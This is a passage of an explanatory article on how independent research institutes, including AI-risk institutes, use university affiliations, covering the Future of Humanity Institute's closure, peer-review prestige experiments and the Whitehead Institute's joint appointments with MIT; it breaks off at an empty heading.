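# How independent research institutes use university affiliations, and what AI-risk institutes gain and risk by them

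## What it means to be affiliated with a university but not hosted by one

An independent institute is a research body with its own legal identity, board, budget and staff, and no university can close it. Such institutes study cancer, theoretical physics, economics and, in the last quarter-century, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them share a professor with a university, supervise its students, or print its name next to their own. An affiliation is any recognised link of this kind, whether it involves the whole institute or a single researcher.

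A hosted centre is legally part of a university, which employs its staff, holds its money and can close it. From outside, it can look identical to an independent institute, with a director, a website and often the word "institute" in its title.

### Five tests of independence

Whether an institute is affiliated with a university or hosted by one depends on who employs its staff, holds its money, appoints its director, owns its name and can close it. Research funders have had to write rules on questions like these because grants depend on the answers. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) provisionally set aside about A$33.8 million in 2026 towards the overheads of independent medical institutes. NHMRC's *2026 Independent Research Institutes Infrastructure Support Scheme (IRIISS) Guidelines* (2026) restrict the money to institutes that are separate legal entities,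 each with a business number that it shares with no other research organisation. No university, hospital or other group may hold a majority on an institute's board. The director must answer only to that board and the researchers to the director, so none of them reports to a university.

In the United States, biomedical and behavioural institutes have a membership body, the Association of Independent Research Institutes (AIRI). AIRI's *Check to See if Your Organization Qualifies for Membership* requires an applicant to have its own audited accounts and employees, and to be able to take grants in its own name instead of through a parent organisation. The applicant's investigators must cite it on their peer-reviewed papers. A "fiscal conduit", which passes money along and has no staff or signage, does not qualify.

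Neither set of rules forbids affiliation. AIRI's *Institutional Membership Application* has a line for any affiliation and another for board members the affiliate appoints, and the NHMRC definition allows university people on a board as long as they are a minority. The criteria don't mention closure, but they imply that a university cannot close an institute that is a separate legal entity with its own board, though the loss of a funder could still force it to close.

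The University of California's rules for its "organized research units" show what being hosted by a university involves. *Regents Policy 2307* lets the university's President set up and close these units after consulting the heads of the campuses and the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. The head of a campus appoints the director of any unit that serves that campus alone. A unit's academic leader must normally have tenure, a permanent academic post from which a university can dismiss a person only for serious cause. Every unit must undergo periodic review to continue. Closing a unit is an ordinary administrative act and need not reflect ill will towards it.

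### Four kinds of link

Affiliations take four main forms, and an institute can have several at once.

- In a joint appointment, one researcher holds posts at an institute and a university at the same time. Canadians call this a cross-appointment. A lighter version is the adjunct post, a university title, usually unpaid or part-time and without tenure, for someone who works elsewhere.
- In a degree partnership, an institute teaches or supervises students and a university awards their degrees, as happens between the Perimeter Institute, a physics institute in Canada, and the University of Waterloo.
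- A visiting arrangement is a temporary stay by a researcher who keeps a post elsewhere, the practice for which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton is best known.
- An affiliation agreement is a written contract between an institute and a university that sets out their link. It may cover any of the other three.

| Link | What the institute usually controls | What the university usually controls |
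|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | The researcher's institute post and the work done in it | The professorial title, promotion and tenure |
| Degree partnership | Day-to-day teaching or supervision on its premises | Admission, grading and the degree |
| Visiting arrangement | Whom it invites and for how long | Whether its own employee may take leave |
| Affiliation agreement | Its board, budget and staff | Its own name, and academic matters |

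"Academic matters" means decisions on hiring and promoting faculty, admitting and grading students, setting the curriculum, and awarding degrees. An institute has to negotiate for a say in any of these. Likewise, the university has no say over the institute's payroll or choice of director unless the two have agreed otherwise.

### Academic legitimacy and its price

Besides students and colleagues, an institute hopes to gain academic legitimacy from these links, meaning that outsiders believe its research meets the standards they expect of universities. Institutes that study speculative or long-range questions need this most. A cancer institute can point to a clinical trial, but someone estimating the chance of human extinction this century, or predicting how machines cleverer than people would behave, may wait decades to find out whether they were right. Until then, readers can judge the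 work by little except the argument itself, who made it and where they work.

Hosting provides that reassurance most fully, but a university's standards also influence what its researchers choose to study. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, experienced both effects. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), reprinted a poem in which Bostrom joked that at Oxford "our spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". Anders Sandberg, the report's author and one of Bostrom's first hires, recalled that early staff felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. New recruits had to satisfy panels that included faculty from outside the institute, and it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from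 disciplines other than philosophy.

Some of this pressure came from a lack of money. Without unrestricted funding, FHI pursued academic grants on less relevant subjects, and an independent institute equally short of money would probably have done the same. The hiring rules, however, came from the host university and still applied after the funding arrived.

### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

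FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff had university contracts and were paid on Oxford's scale, and its grants went into an account within the Faculty. An administrator coined a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the effort it took to get one small grant into the account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Even so, the arrangement lasted for years, and FHI grew from a director and three salaried researchers to around 40 staff. In 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded it £13.3 million. According to Sandberg, the donation behind that grant was the largest the Faculty had ever received.

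The Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it began a freeze on FHI's recruitment and fundraising, so much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. FHI's biggest team left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough found that negotiation occasionally eased the hiring freeze, but that by June 2022 headcount was back to its 2017 level. Ough also described a COVID-19 forecasting project that was offered philanthropic money to expand, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

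The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. An Oxford spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close the institute after doing so, and thought researchers elsewhere at Oxford were likely to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. A racist email from 1996 had surfaced in January 2023 and led to a suspension and an investigation, which ended in Bostrom's favour. Bostrom had asked whether the email played any part in the closure, and the university said it had not.

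Nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side, since the Faculty's chair chose not to comment to Ough, but former staff don't blame Oxford for everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are minor, such as trips without risk assessments and a guest's uncancelled SIM card that the Faculty kept paying for. Sandberg conceded that the institute had put too little effort into university politics. FHI and the Faculty also disagreed about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Ough suggested that a more conventional centre could get along with the same Faculty, and gave Oxford's Global Priorities Institute as the example. That institute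 also closed, at the end of July 2025, and its closing notice gives no reason.

Whoever was more at fault, the Faculty could stop FHI's hiring and let its contracts lapse without the consent of its director or donors. FHI had always hired on contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible, and this made it easier for the Faculty to let the contracts lapse. FHI's senior staff discussed leaving the university altogether, but they were reluctant to give up an association they valued.

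Scott Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the closure as a reason to make a new AI governance institute freestanding, with an endowment its donors cannot take back. One closure is weak evidence for a general rule about universities. But Wallsten also worries about other kinds of host, and points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its own AI Safety Institute in under two years.

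### Why AI-risk research grew up outside universities

Much of the research on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI has never had a university host. AI-risk institutes, the non-profit research bodies that mainly study such harm, have typically started on their own. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. A well-known exception is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a centre hosted by Berkeley that the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up in 2016.

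Indifference among academics was part of the reason. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from an online publication about AI, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. US federal funding agencies had little appetite for the work either, so the money came from private donors, who could give it straight to a new non-profit. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

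Speed also mattered. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a couple of years have little patience for peer review, and presumably even less for a process that takes 308 emails.

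Pay and computing power also draw researchers away from universities. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. This explains why researchers move to companies better than it explains the growth of non-profits, since a charity cannot train models on that scale either. But a well-funded non-profit can pay more than a doctoral stipend and move faster than a university department.

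The indifference has largely gone. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But by then the institutes had their own donors and ways of publishing. Transformer argues that the field gave up the "inherited legitimacy" of academia by building these, and people inside and outside the field now disagree about whether it has become too insular. An AI-risk institute can use affiliation to recover some of that legitimacy while keeping control of its hiring and money.

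## How much a university's name adds to credibility

Affiliation can restore an institute's academic legitimacy only if readers judge the same work more favorably when it carries a university's name. Acceptance rates alone can't show that they do. Famous universities hire strong researchers, so their papers may be accepted more often because the work is better. To separate the name's effect from the quality of the work, experimenters keep the text fixed and change the name, or show the name to some readers and hide it from others.

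### The resubmitted psychology papers

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took twelve articles that psychology journals had already published and replaced the authors and their institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They then resubmitted the articles to the same journals 18 to 32 months after first publication. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the articles were resubmissions, so nine went through full review. The journals rejected eight of those nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

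The invented employers sound like small independent institutes, but Peters and Ceci changed the author and the employer together, so their study can't show which of the two put the referees off. They also had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names.

The study appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentary from many fields, and its method set off a debate about research ethics. One commentary, Armstrong's *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (1982), used a review of research on journals to offer a mock "author's formula" for getting published, which advised against important problems, surprising results and clear writing. If referees really behave like that, they can reject a sound paper for reasons unrelated to the author's affiliation.

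Referees may also simply disagree with one another. The organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later sent some papers through two parallel reviews, and the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted. At those rates, between three and six of the nine psychology papers should have been accepted a second time, but only one was. The difference could reflect a real effect of prestige, but nine papers are too few to measure it, and they come from a different field.

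### Reviewers who could see the institution

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a much larger experiment at WSDM, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins and colleagues split the reviewers at random into a single-blind pool, which could see authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind pool, which could not. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each pool. They used the double-blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then estimated how much the single-blind reviewers favoured papers from well-known sources over others of similar quality.

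Having an author from one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.58. Having a famous author, defined as one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and a hundred overall, multiplied them by 1.63. Having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. If a paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review, the university's name would raise it to about 40% and the company's to about 47%. The model estimated these effects together, so the university effect isn't just due to its professors' fame.

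Working at a university of any kind made no detectable difference. Tomkins and colleagues compared papers written mostly by academics with the rest, whose authors worked for companies, governments or non-profits or had no affiliation. The odds multiplier was 1.07, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of the non-academic papers came from large companies, so the result is weak evidence about small non-profits. Still, the result suggests that these reviewers cared more about an institution's rank than about whether it was a university.

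The 1.58 has a wide margin of error, roughly 1.1 to 2.3, and the experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers and the organisers made final decisions. The reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer and leaned towards top universities and companies. Someone who picks a paper because it comes from an admired laboratory may already be well disposed towards it. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this kind of bidding, and a popular way of assigning reviewers, can make a test more likely to find bias where there is none.

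An earlier experiment in economics had a different result. Between 1987 and 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at top institutions did about equally well either way, while authors at middling institutions and authors outside academia did better when referees could see who they were. This suggests that a non-academic address was not a handicap, perhaps because economists outside universities often work at central banks, whose names also add credibility.

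### The famous person and the famous place

An institute that appoints a well-known professor gets both the professor's name and the university's. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the author's name by holding the university constant. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42, wrote a finance paper together at Chapman University. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

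| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (early-career researcher) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These percentages come from 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so the author's name could not influence who agreed to review. The text was identical and the two authors had the same employer, so the institution cannot explain the gap of over 40 points in rejections. Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper. Among those who replied to an invitation that named the author, 38.5% agreed when the name was Smith and 28.5% when it was Inoua.

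The paper shows that a university post does little to make up for a junior researcher being unknown. When an institute's standing rises after it recruits a famous professor, outsiders may be responding to the professor and hardly at all to the university. But this is one paper in one field, with an unusually large difference in fame, so it can't show how much an ordinary professor's name helps.

In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate one abstract each. They varied only where the supposed author worked: at an elite American university such as Harvard or MIT, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. The average difference in ratings was close to zero on a scale from 4 to 20, and the data rule out anything larger than about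 0.3 points. Political scientists were less willing to give a conference slot to an author from an elite university.

Only about 7% of the scientists who received the invitation completed the survey, and their answers had no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that these scientists had agreed to read the abstract, whereas scientists may otherwise skip papers from obscure institutions without reading them. The same article describes a different result where real decisions were at stake. In a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, letting reviewers see who the authors were helped prestigious American institutions more than it helped less prestigious ones.

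All the invented authors in the survey worked at universities, so Nielsen and colleagues measured how much credibility Harvard adds compared with a less prestigious university. They did not measure the effect of having a university affiliation at all, which is what an independent institute would want to know.

### Machine-learning conferences

The evidence closest to the work of AI-risk institutes comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. ICLR is double-blind. When reviewers' scores don't settle the outcome, an area chair decides. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, focusing on the 10,416 with scores closest to the acceptance threshold. Among papers with equal scores, chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution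 less often than those with one, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 points in the other. The gap was 2.8 points among new submissions in 2026.

Almost all of the gap came from papers that were already online before the decision, so a chair could find out who wrote them. The gap was 3.4 points for these papers and 0.2 points for the rest. AI researchers often post their work early, and an institute that does so gives up most of the protection of blind review.

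Ibrahim and colleagues counted a paper as prestigious if at least one author came from a top-25 institution. If chairs judge prestige the same way, one co-author from such an institution could be enough to close the gap. This is speculative because the study was observational. Researchers choose whether to post a paper early, and those who are confident or well-connected may choose differently from the rest. Under a stricter test, the 2019 to 2025 gap was not statistically significant, but the 2026 gap was.

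The gap doesn't prove that the chairs were unfair, either. If they had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have been cited more, but they were cited less. Chairs may have been using an author's institution as a fairly accurate guide to quality, although papers from prestigious universities also attract citations for reasons other than merit. Whether or not the chairs were fair, a better-known affiliation would help an institute's papers.

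*Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, calls institutional prestige the most consistently documented source of advantage linked to an author's identity. "Consistently" seems too strong given the results of Blank and of Nielsen and colleagues. Still, authors behave as if reputation counts. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* reports that when the physics publisher IOP Publishing encouraged people to anonymise their submissions, the most-cited first authors were less likely to do it.

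### Civil servants, think tanks and the public

Officials who read policy research often don't know the subject as referees do, and a university's name seems to matter much more to them. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in the government of British Columbia to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. The summaries came from academics, think tanks and research-based advocacy groups, but Doberstein randomly reassigned the authorship for half of the analysts.

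A summary from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage research when it carried the institute's name. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher credibility rating nearly quadrupled. Conversely, the odds of a higher rating for a real University of Toronto study fell by 68% when Doberstein attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank. Doberstein gives these figures in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. He told UBC Okanagan News (*Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016) that many officials were "in essence giving academics a free pass".

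The pattern held elsewhere in Canada. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) covered 701 analysts in four provincial governments and reported a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for work from think tanks and, most of all, advocacy groups. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein, 2017), a replication in three of those provinces, supported these findings, including that analysts give much less credence to sources they see as ideological.

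The results are harder to apply to AI-risk institutes because the Fraser Institute and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives have well-known political leanings, and analysts may have marked them down for those leanings rather than for lacking a university. An AI-risk institute without such leanings might escape most of the penalty. But officials who think it exists to raise an alarm could treat it as an advocacy group, and a university's name would then add a great deal to its credibility.

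Officials can also rate a source as credible without acting on its advice. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, measured what officials did after receiving advice, in an experiment covering 5,678 Spanish municipalities. Most of the municipalities received the same research finding, that a better Wikipedia page attracts tourists. When the finding came from a think tank or newspaper on the local government's side of politics, municipalities were over 65% more likely to improve their pages than those that received no message. A source on the opposite side had almost no effect. A respected foreign research institution with no obvious politics had about half the effect of a politically aligned think tank, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either the aligned think tank's effect or no effect.

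In a separate survey experiment with 1,600 Spanish policymakers, the neutral institution changed beliefs about a different policy as much as a friendly think tank did. Officials may therefore believe a neutral source without acting on what it tells them. If so, academic standing would help an institute more in persuading a ministry that a risk is real than in getting a rule passed.

Officials also seem to pay little attention to the features of a study that academics use to judge it. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which 1,713 employees of American local governments chose between hypothetical programmes. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could have been chance.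 The survey did not vary who had done the research, but officials who give so little weight to method must be judging credibility by something else, and the institution's name is an obvious candidate.

Researchers still have no systematic account of whether the general public cares if an expert works at a university, a government agency or a think tank. Survey questions tend to ask about "experts" in the abstract, and that flattering word may inflate the trust people report. If an AI-risk institute wants a university's name to win over voters, it is relying on evidence about referees and civil servants rather than voters.

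### How standing passes from one body to another

Sociologists who study young companies theorize that outsiders, who can't judge a newcomer directly, look at who has chosen to deal with it. Outsiders assume that a prominent partner has looked into the newcomer and has its own reputation to protect, so they give the newcomer some of the partner's standing. *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) applied this idea to young technology companies seeking investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, investors faced with a short track record and early-stage science turn to cues that are easier to assess.

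On this account, an endorsement should help a new organisation most and matter less as outsiders get better evidence. Outsiders can eventually judge a company by whether its product sells. AI-risk institutes get no such early test, so they may depend on their endorsers' reputations for much longer. An endorsement should also matter less if the endorser gives it freely. If a university gives an adjunct title to anyone who asks, outsiders learn nothing about a person from the title.

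The ICLR results fit this theory quite well, since the gap appeared among papers whose scores left the decision open and whose authors a chair could identify. The Nobel experiment fits it less well, because the referees could read the whole paper and judge it for themselves, yet the name still swayed them. As evidence improves, a famous name may lose influence more slowly than the theory implies, at least when the evidence takes effort to weigh.

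### From a full university post to a looser tie

There is strong evidence that a full university post adds credibility with Canadian officials, who rated identical work as more credible when they thought academics had written it. Among specialist referees, the advantage is smaller and less certain, and it seems to depend on the university's rank. None of these experiments tested how much credibility a looser tie adds, or compared a professor with an adjunct. Doberstein's analysts read work attributed to "University of Toronto academics" or to a think tank, but never to a think tank with a University of Toronto affiliation.

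The value of those ties depends on how readers combine the names of the institute and the university. If readers notice only the more prestigious name, an adjunct title would add nearly as much credibility as a chair. If they go by the employer, it would add very little. Readers who suspect that an institute is exaggerating its university ties might even trust it less than if it hadn't mentioned them. Researchers could test this with Doberstein's design by adding only one more label to the same summaries.

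Endorsement theory suggests, as a rough guide, that a tie should add more credibility the more checking outsiders believe the university has done. A joint appointment should therefore count for more than a university's logo on an institute's website, because the university has to judge the researcher before granting the title.

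## Joint appointments

A joint appointment requires a university to accept another organisation's employee as one of its own professors. The two sides have to agree on who can open a search and block a candidate, who pays, who grants tenure, and where the professor works and teaches. They also need rules on who owns inventions, which institution's name goes on papers, and what happens to one post if the other ends.

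The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have shared professors since 1982. The institute is beside MIT's campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had 19 senior scientists, called Members, in late 2025. A Whitehead job advertisement, *Chief Financial Officer and Treasurer*, describes the institute as "wholly independent in its governance, finances, and research programs", yet all its faculty hold tenured or tenure-track posts at MIT. MIT's catalogue entry, *Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research*, also describes these posts as the basis of the affiliation.

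### One appointment, from the advertisement to the exit

In 2026 the Whitehead Institute and MIT jointly advertised for an assistant professor to start in July 2027 or later. Candidates applied through the institute's website, and the contact for the post worked in its director's office, so the institute ran the first stage of the search.

The Whitehead Institute (2025) says its members are hired through "a joint appointment process" with MIT's Department of Biology. Only MIT can make someone an MIT professor, and only the institute can offer a laboratory in its building, so either can stop an appointment by refusing its part. The 2026 advertisement invited applications from chemists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists as well as biologists, and promised the successful candidate a place in whichever MIT department suited their work. A computer scientist would presumably have to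 satisfy professors in a different department.

The institute is "solely responsible" for its Members' salaries and research, but the advertisement listed MIT's pay range, $143,200 to $154,000 for nine months. American universities commonly pay professors only for the academic year, and professors cover the summer from grants. The institute therefore pays roughly what MIT would, and MIT gets a professor to teach its students without paying the salary.

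MIT decides on an assistant professor a second time when they come up for tenure, a few years after they start. When the institute was still a plan, Fuchsberg reported in *Council Debates MIT Research Facility* that its professors would have tenure at both MIT and the institute. In principle the institute could keep someone whom MIT had denied tenure, but all its faculty are MIT professors, so a denial would probably end that person's career at the institute too.

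The professor has a laboratory, office, equipment and start-up money at the institute, and teaches at MIT. In *The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research* (Fink 1996), Gerald Fink, then the director, wrote that the 13 faculty members took a full part in the Biology Department but did their research at the institute. The building also held 56 MIT graduate students and 35 MIT undergraduates. An institute that cannot award degrees would struggle to attract so many students by itself, and they are a large part of what it gets in return for paying the professors' salaries.

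When a professor has two employers, the rights to an invention seem to go to the one that receives the research money. Since 1980, American law has generally let a non-profit that receives a federal grant keep the rights to inventions made with that money, and the institute competes for federal grants itself. Fink wrote that the institute licensed the patents on discoveries made there, and by 1996 it had more than 50 licensing agreements, on products from candidate AIDS vaccines to robots.

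Members usually list both Whitehead and MIT as their addresses on papers. This does MIT no harm and helps the institute a lot, since it would otherwise be overshadowed by its larger neighbour. The Whitehead Institute's *History* recounts that in 1990 the Institute for Scientific Information, a company that counted citations, named Whitehead the top research institution in the world in molecular biology and genetics. The company could not have ranked the institute separately if Whitehead's scientists had signed their papers only as MIT professors.

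The hardest part of a joint appointment to plan is how it ends. Someone with tenure at two places has separate rights at each, and dismissal by one does not automatically end the other post. If the institute ran out of money, MIT could be left with tenured professors whose salaries it had never budgeted for. The institute, in turn, would still employ a scientist whom MIT had dismissed and who could no longer supervise MIT students. A sensible contract specifies who takes over the salary, for how long, and who keeps the grants and equipment.

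### What three universities asked of Edwin Whitehead

These terms came out of a long search for a partner. Edwin "Jack" Whitehead had built Technicon, a maker of laboratory instruments, and sold it in 1980 for more than $400 million. For over a decade he had wanted to found a self-governing institute attached to a leading research university. In 1980 he was talking to at least three of them, and memos from those talks show how much universities can differ in what they ask in return for the same connection.

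Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who was president of Rockefeller University in New York, thought the formal affiliation should be minimal unless the new institute was subordinate to Rockefeller. The university's *New Possibility for Whitehead Institute*, a confidential memo of 22 May 1980, ruled out any joint academic structures. Lederberg did not want to sit on the institute's board or to have any other Rockefeller officer sit there by right. A few joint appointments might follow, but the university would have to assess the controls on them carefully.

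According to the same memo, Rockefeller hoped to collect a substantial ground rent for a car park on which the institute could build. It also suggested that the university might take control of the buildings, the endowment or the whole institute after 20 or 30 years. An institute that accepted this would have started with almost no formal tie to the university and later become a hosted centre.

A month later, Rockefeller University's officers laid out four possibilities in *Options for Whitehead Institute* (1980), each offering the institute more help and less independence than the one before. In the first, Rockefeller would help recruit senior staff for a few months without pay, and the institute would settle off campus. In the second, the institute would be an ordinary tenant paying full price, with explicit procedures for reviewing any joint appointment. In the third, Rockefeller would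 supply land and services below their value and receive a "substantial, if not quite controlling" role in governance and research decisions. In the fourth, the university would own the institute and give it a strong advisory council.

On 9 October 1980, Edwin Whitehead visited MIT and Harvard Medical School with the biologist David Baltimore, who would become his institute's first director, and the physician Lewis Thomas. At Harvard they met the dean, Daniel Tosteson. Harvard expected the vast majority of the institute's senior staff to hold joint appointments, and it would insist on its normal search procedures for those appointments. In a memo the next day, Whitehead (1980) concluded that this would give the medical school "virtual power of selection". The institute could appoint a senior person without Harvard's approval only as a very rare exception.

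Whitehead, the founder, accepted the arrangement because he thought Harvard's searches would give the board "a fine quality control precaution". He expected any trouble to fall on the director, Baltimore, who might want to hire someone Harvard didn't, but Baltimore said he could live with that. Whitehead's reasoning is sound as far as the board is concerned, since a board made up largely of lay people can't tell a brilliant molecular biologist from a merely confident one, and a demanding university will do the checking for free. But the arrangement restricts the director's choice of hires, and a less relaxed director than Baltimore might have refused it. Whitehead also admitted to being "a little confused" by the conversation, so his summary may have made Harvard's position seem clearer than it was.

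MIT's president, Paul Gray, its provost, Francis Low, and Eugene Brown of the Department of Biology had met the three visitors that afternoon. MIT already had arrangements with free-standing institutes, and the three MIT representatives did not object to an independent board, though they thought MIT should have one or two seats on it. In a second memo, Whitehead (1980) recorded offering MIT biologists about a quarter of the building in exchange for a site. The offer was meant to give the university extra space and create closer ties between its scientists and the institute's.

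Whitehead and MIT eventually agreed on a joint process for choosing scientists and MIT professorships for all of them, which is close to what Harvard had asked for. MIT looks much the easier partner in the two memos, but the memo on the MIT meeting doesn't mention who would choose the scientists. Whitehead complained that about 90% of that meeting was spent on where to put the building. MIT did give way early on the board. Other founders can probably also expect a university to guard academic matters but give way more readily on the institute's own management.

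MIT's leaders said they would be less nervous about an independent institute the further it was from the centre of campus. The building eventually went up in Kendall Square, next to the campus.

### The faculty's objections and the size of the gift

MIT's professors were harder to persuade than its administrators. At a faculty meeting in 1981, critics asked whether institute scientists might get special treatment in tenure decisions, and whether they would feel more loyal to the institute than to MIT. The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility* also reported a letter in which Low conceded "some difficulties" but said the benefits definitely outweighed them. Supporters argued that the institute would add to MIT's prestige.

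The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (1)* (1981) reported that MIT had agreed to give tenured professorships to people whom a separate organisation would in effect employ. It added that MIT had reportedly preferred simply to receive the money. The MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, approved the plan in December 1981 despite objections from professors who thought it would damage the university's academic integrity. MIT and the organisation signed an agreement in 1982.

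The worry about tenure was reasonable. If an outside body offers to pay a professor's salary indefinitely, the department has a financial reason to accept, and may judge that candidate slightly more favorably than one it would have to pay itself. A joint search guards against this only if the department is willing to turn such candidates down. MIT also had particular reason to worry about loyalty, since the institute drew its first faculty from MIT's Biology Department.

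Contemporary reports disagreed about how much money was involved, largely because they added up different things.

| Account | Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|---|
| The Harvard Crimson, 1981 | $127 million | $20 million for the building, a $100 million endowment and $7.5 million for MIT |
| The Christian Science Monitor, 1981 | $130 million | A rounded figure |
| Fuchsberg, 1982 | $100 million | Probably the endowment alone |
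| Whitehead Institute, later | $135 million | $35 million for the building, with an endowment making up the rest |

The Crimson's three items add up to its total of $127.5 million. The larger figure, $135 million, also appears in MIT News' 1992 obituary, *Whitehead Founder Dies*. The totals differ mainly because of the building. Whitehead was discussing $35 million for construction with Rockefeller as early as May 1980, so the Crimson's $20 million may have left out equipment, which the institute's own account includes. The $135 million seems to leave out MIT's $7.5 million.

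None of the totals seems to include the $5 million a year that Whitehead promised for running costs until the endowment arrived. If the institute received the full amount every year from 1982 until his death in 1992, those payments added about $50 million.

MIT's own share was small, $7.5 million, which a university spokesman said was for "unforeseen costs". The Crimson's report did not list any, but an obvious candidate is the salary of a tenured professor whose institute can no longer pay it. An institute without Whitehead's fortune could still offer a university some of this protection, for example by setting aside a year or two of salary for each shared professor.

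Although the institute and MIT are formally independent of each other, some people have held roles at both. The institute's founder became a life member of the MIT Corporation in 1989. His three children were lifetime members of the institute's board, and MIT News later reported that one of them, Susan Whitehead, was its acting chair while serving on the MIT Corporation and on the committee that visits the Biology Department. Such overlaps help the two organisations understand each other, but they also make it less clear whose interests a person is defending when the two disagree.

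The institute recovered some freedom in hiring through a junior post, the Whitehead Fellowship, which let it take the first risk on a researcher alone and let MIT decide later with much better evidence. Whitehead Fellows run their own laboratories straight after their doctorates, have no teaching duties and do not need to be MIT professors. One early Fellow was Eric Lander, a mathematician at Harvard Business School who wanted to apply mathematics to genetics. A biology department might well have hesitated over his application, but the institute paid for him to try. By 1996 he was a Member of the institute, an MIT professor of biology and the head of the largest federally funded genome centre in the United States.

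*Establishing a successful biomedical research institute* (Kong, 2002) lists affiliation with a top university, in this case MIT, among the factors critical to the institute's success, along with good scientists, the endowment, sound decisions, a collegial culture and a location with a lot of biomedical research. Kong studied a single institute that had already succeeded, so the thesis can't show which factors mattered most. MIT probably also contributed to at least two of the other factors, by helping to attract the scientists and by being part of the location.

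### Perimeter and Santa Fe

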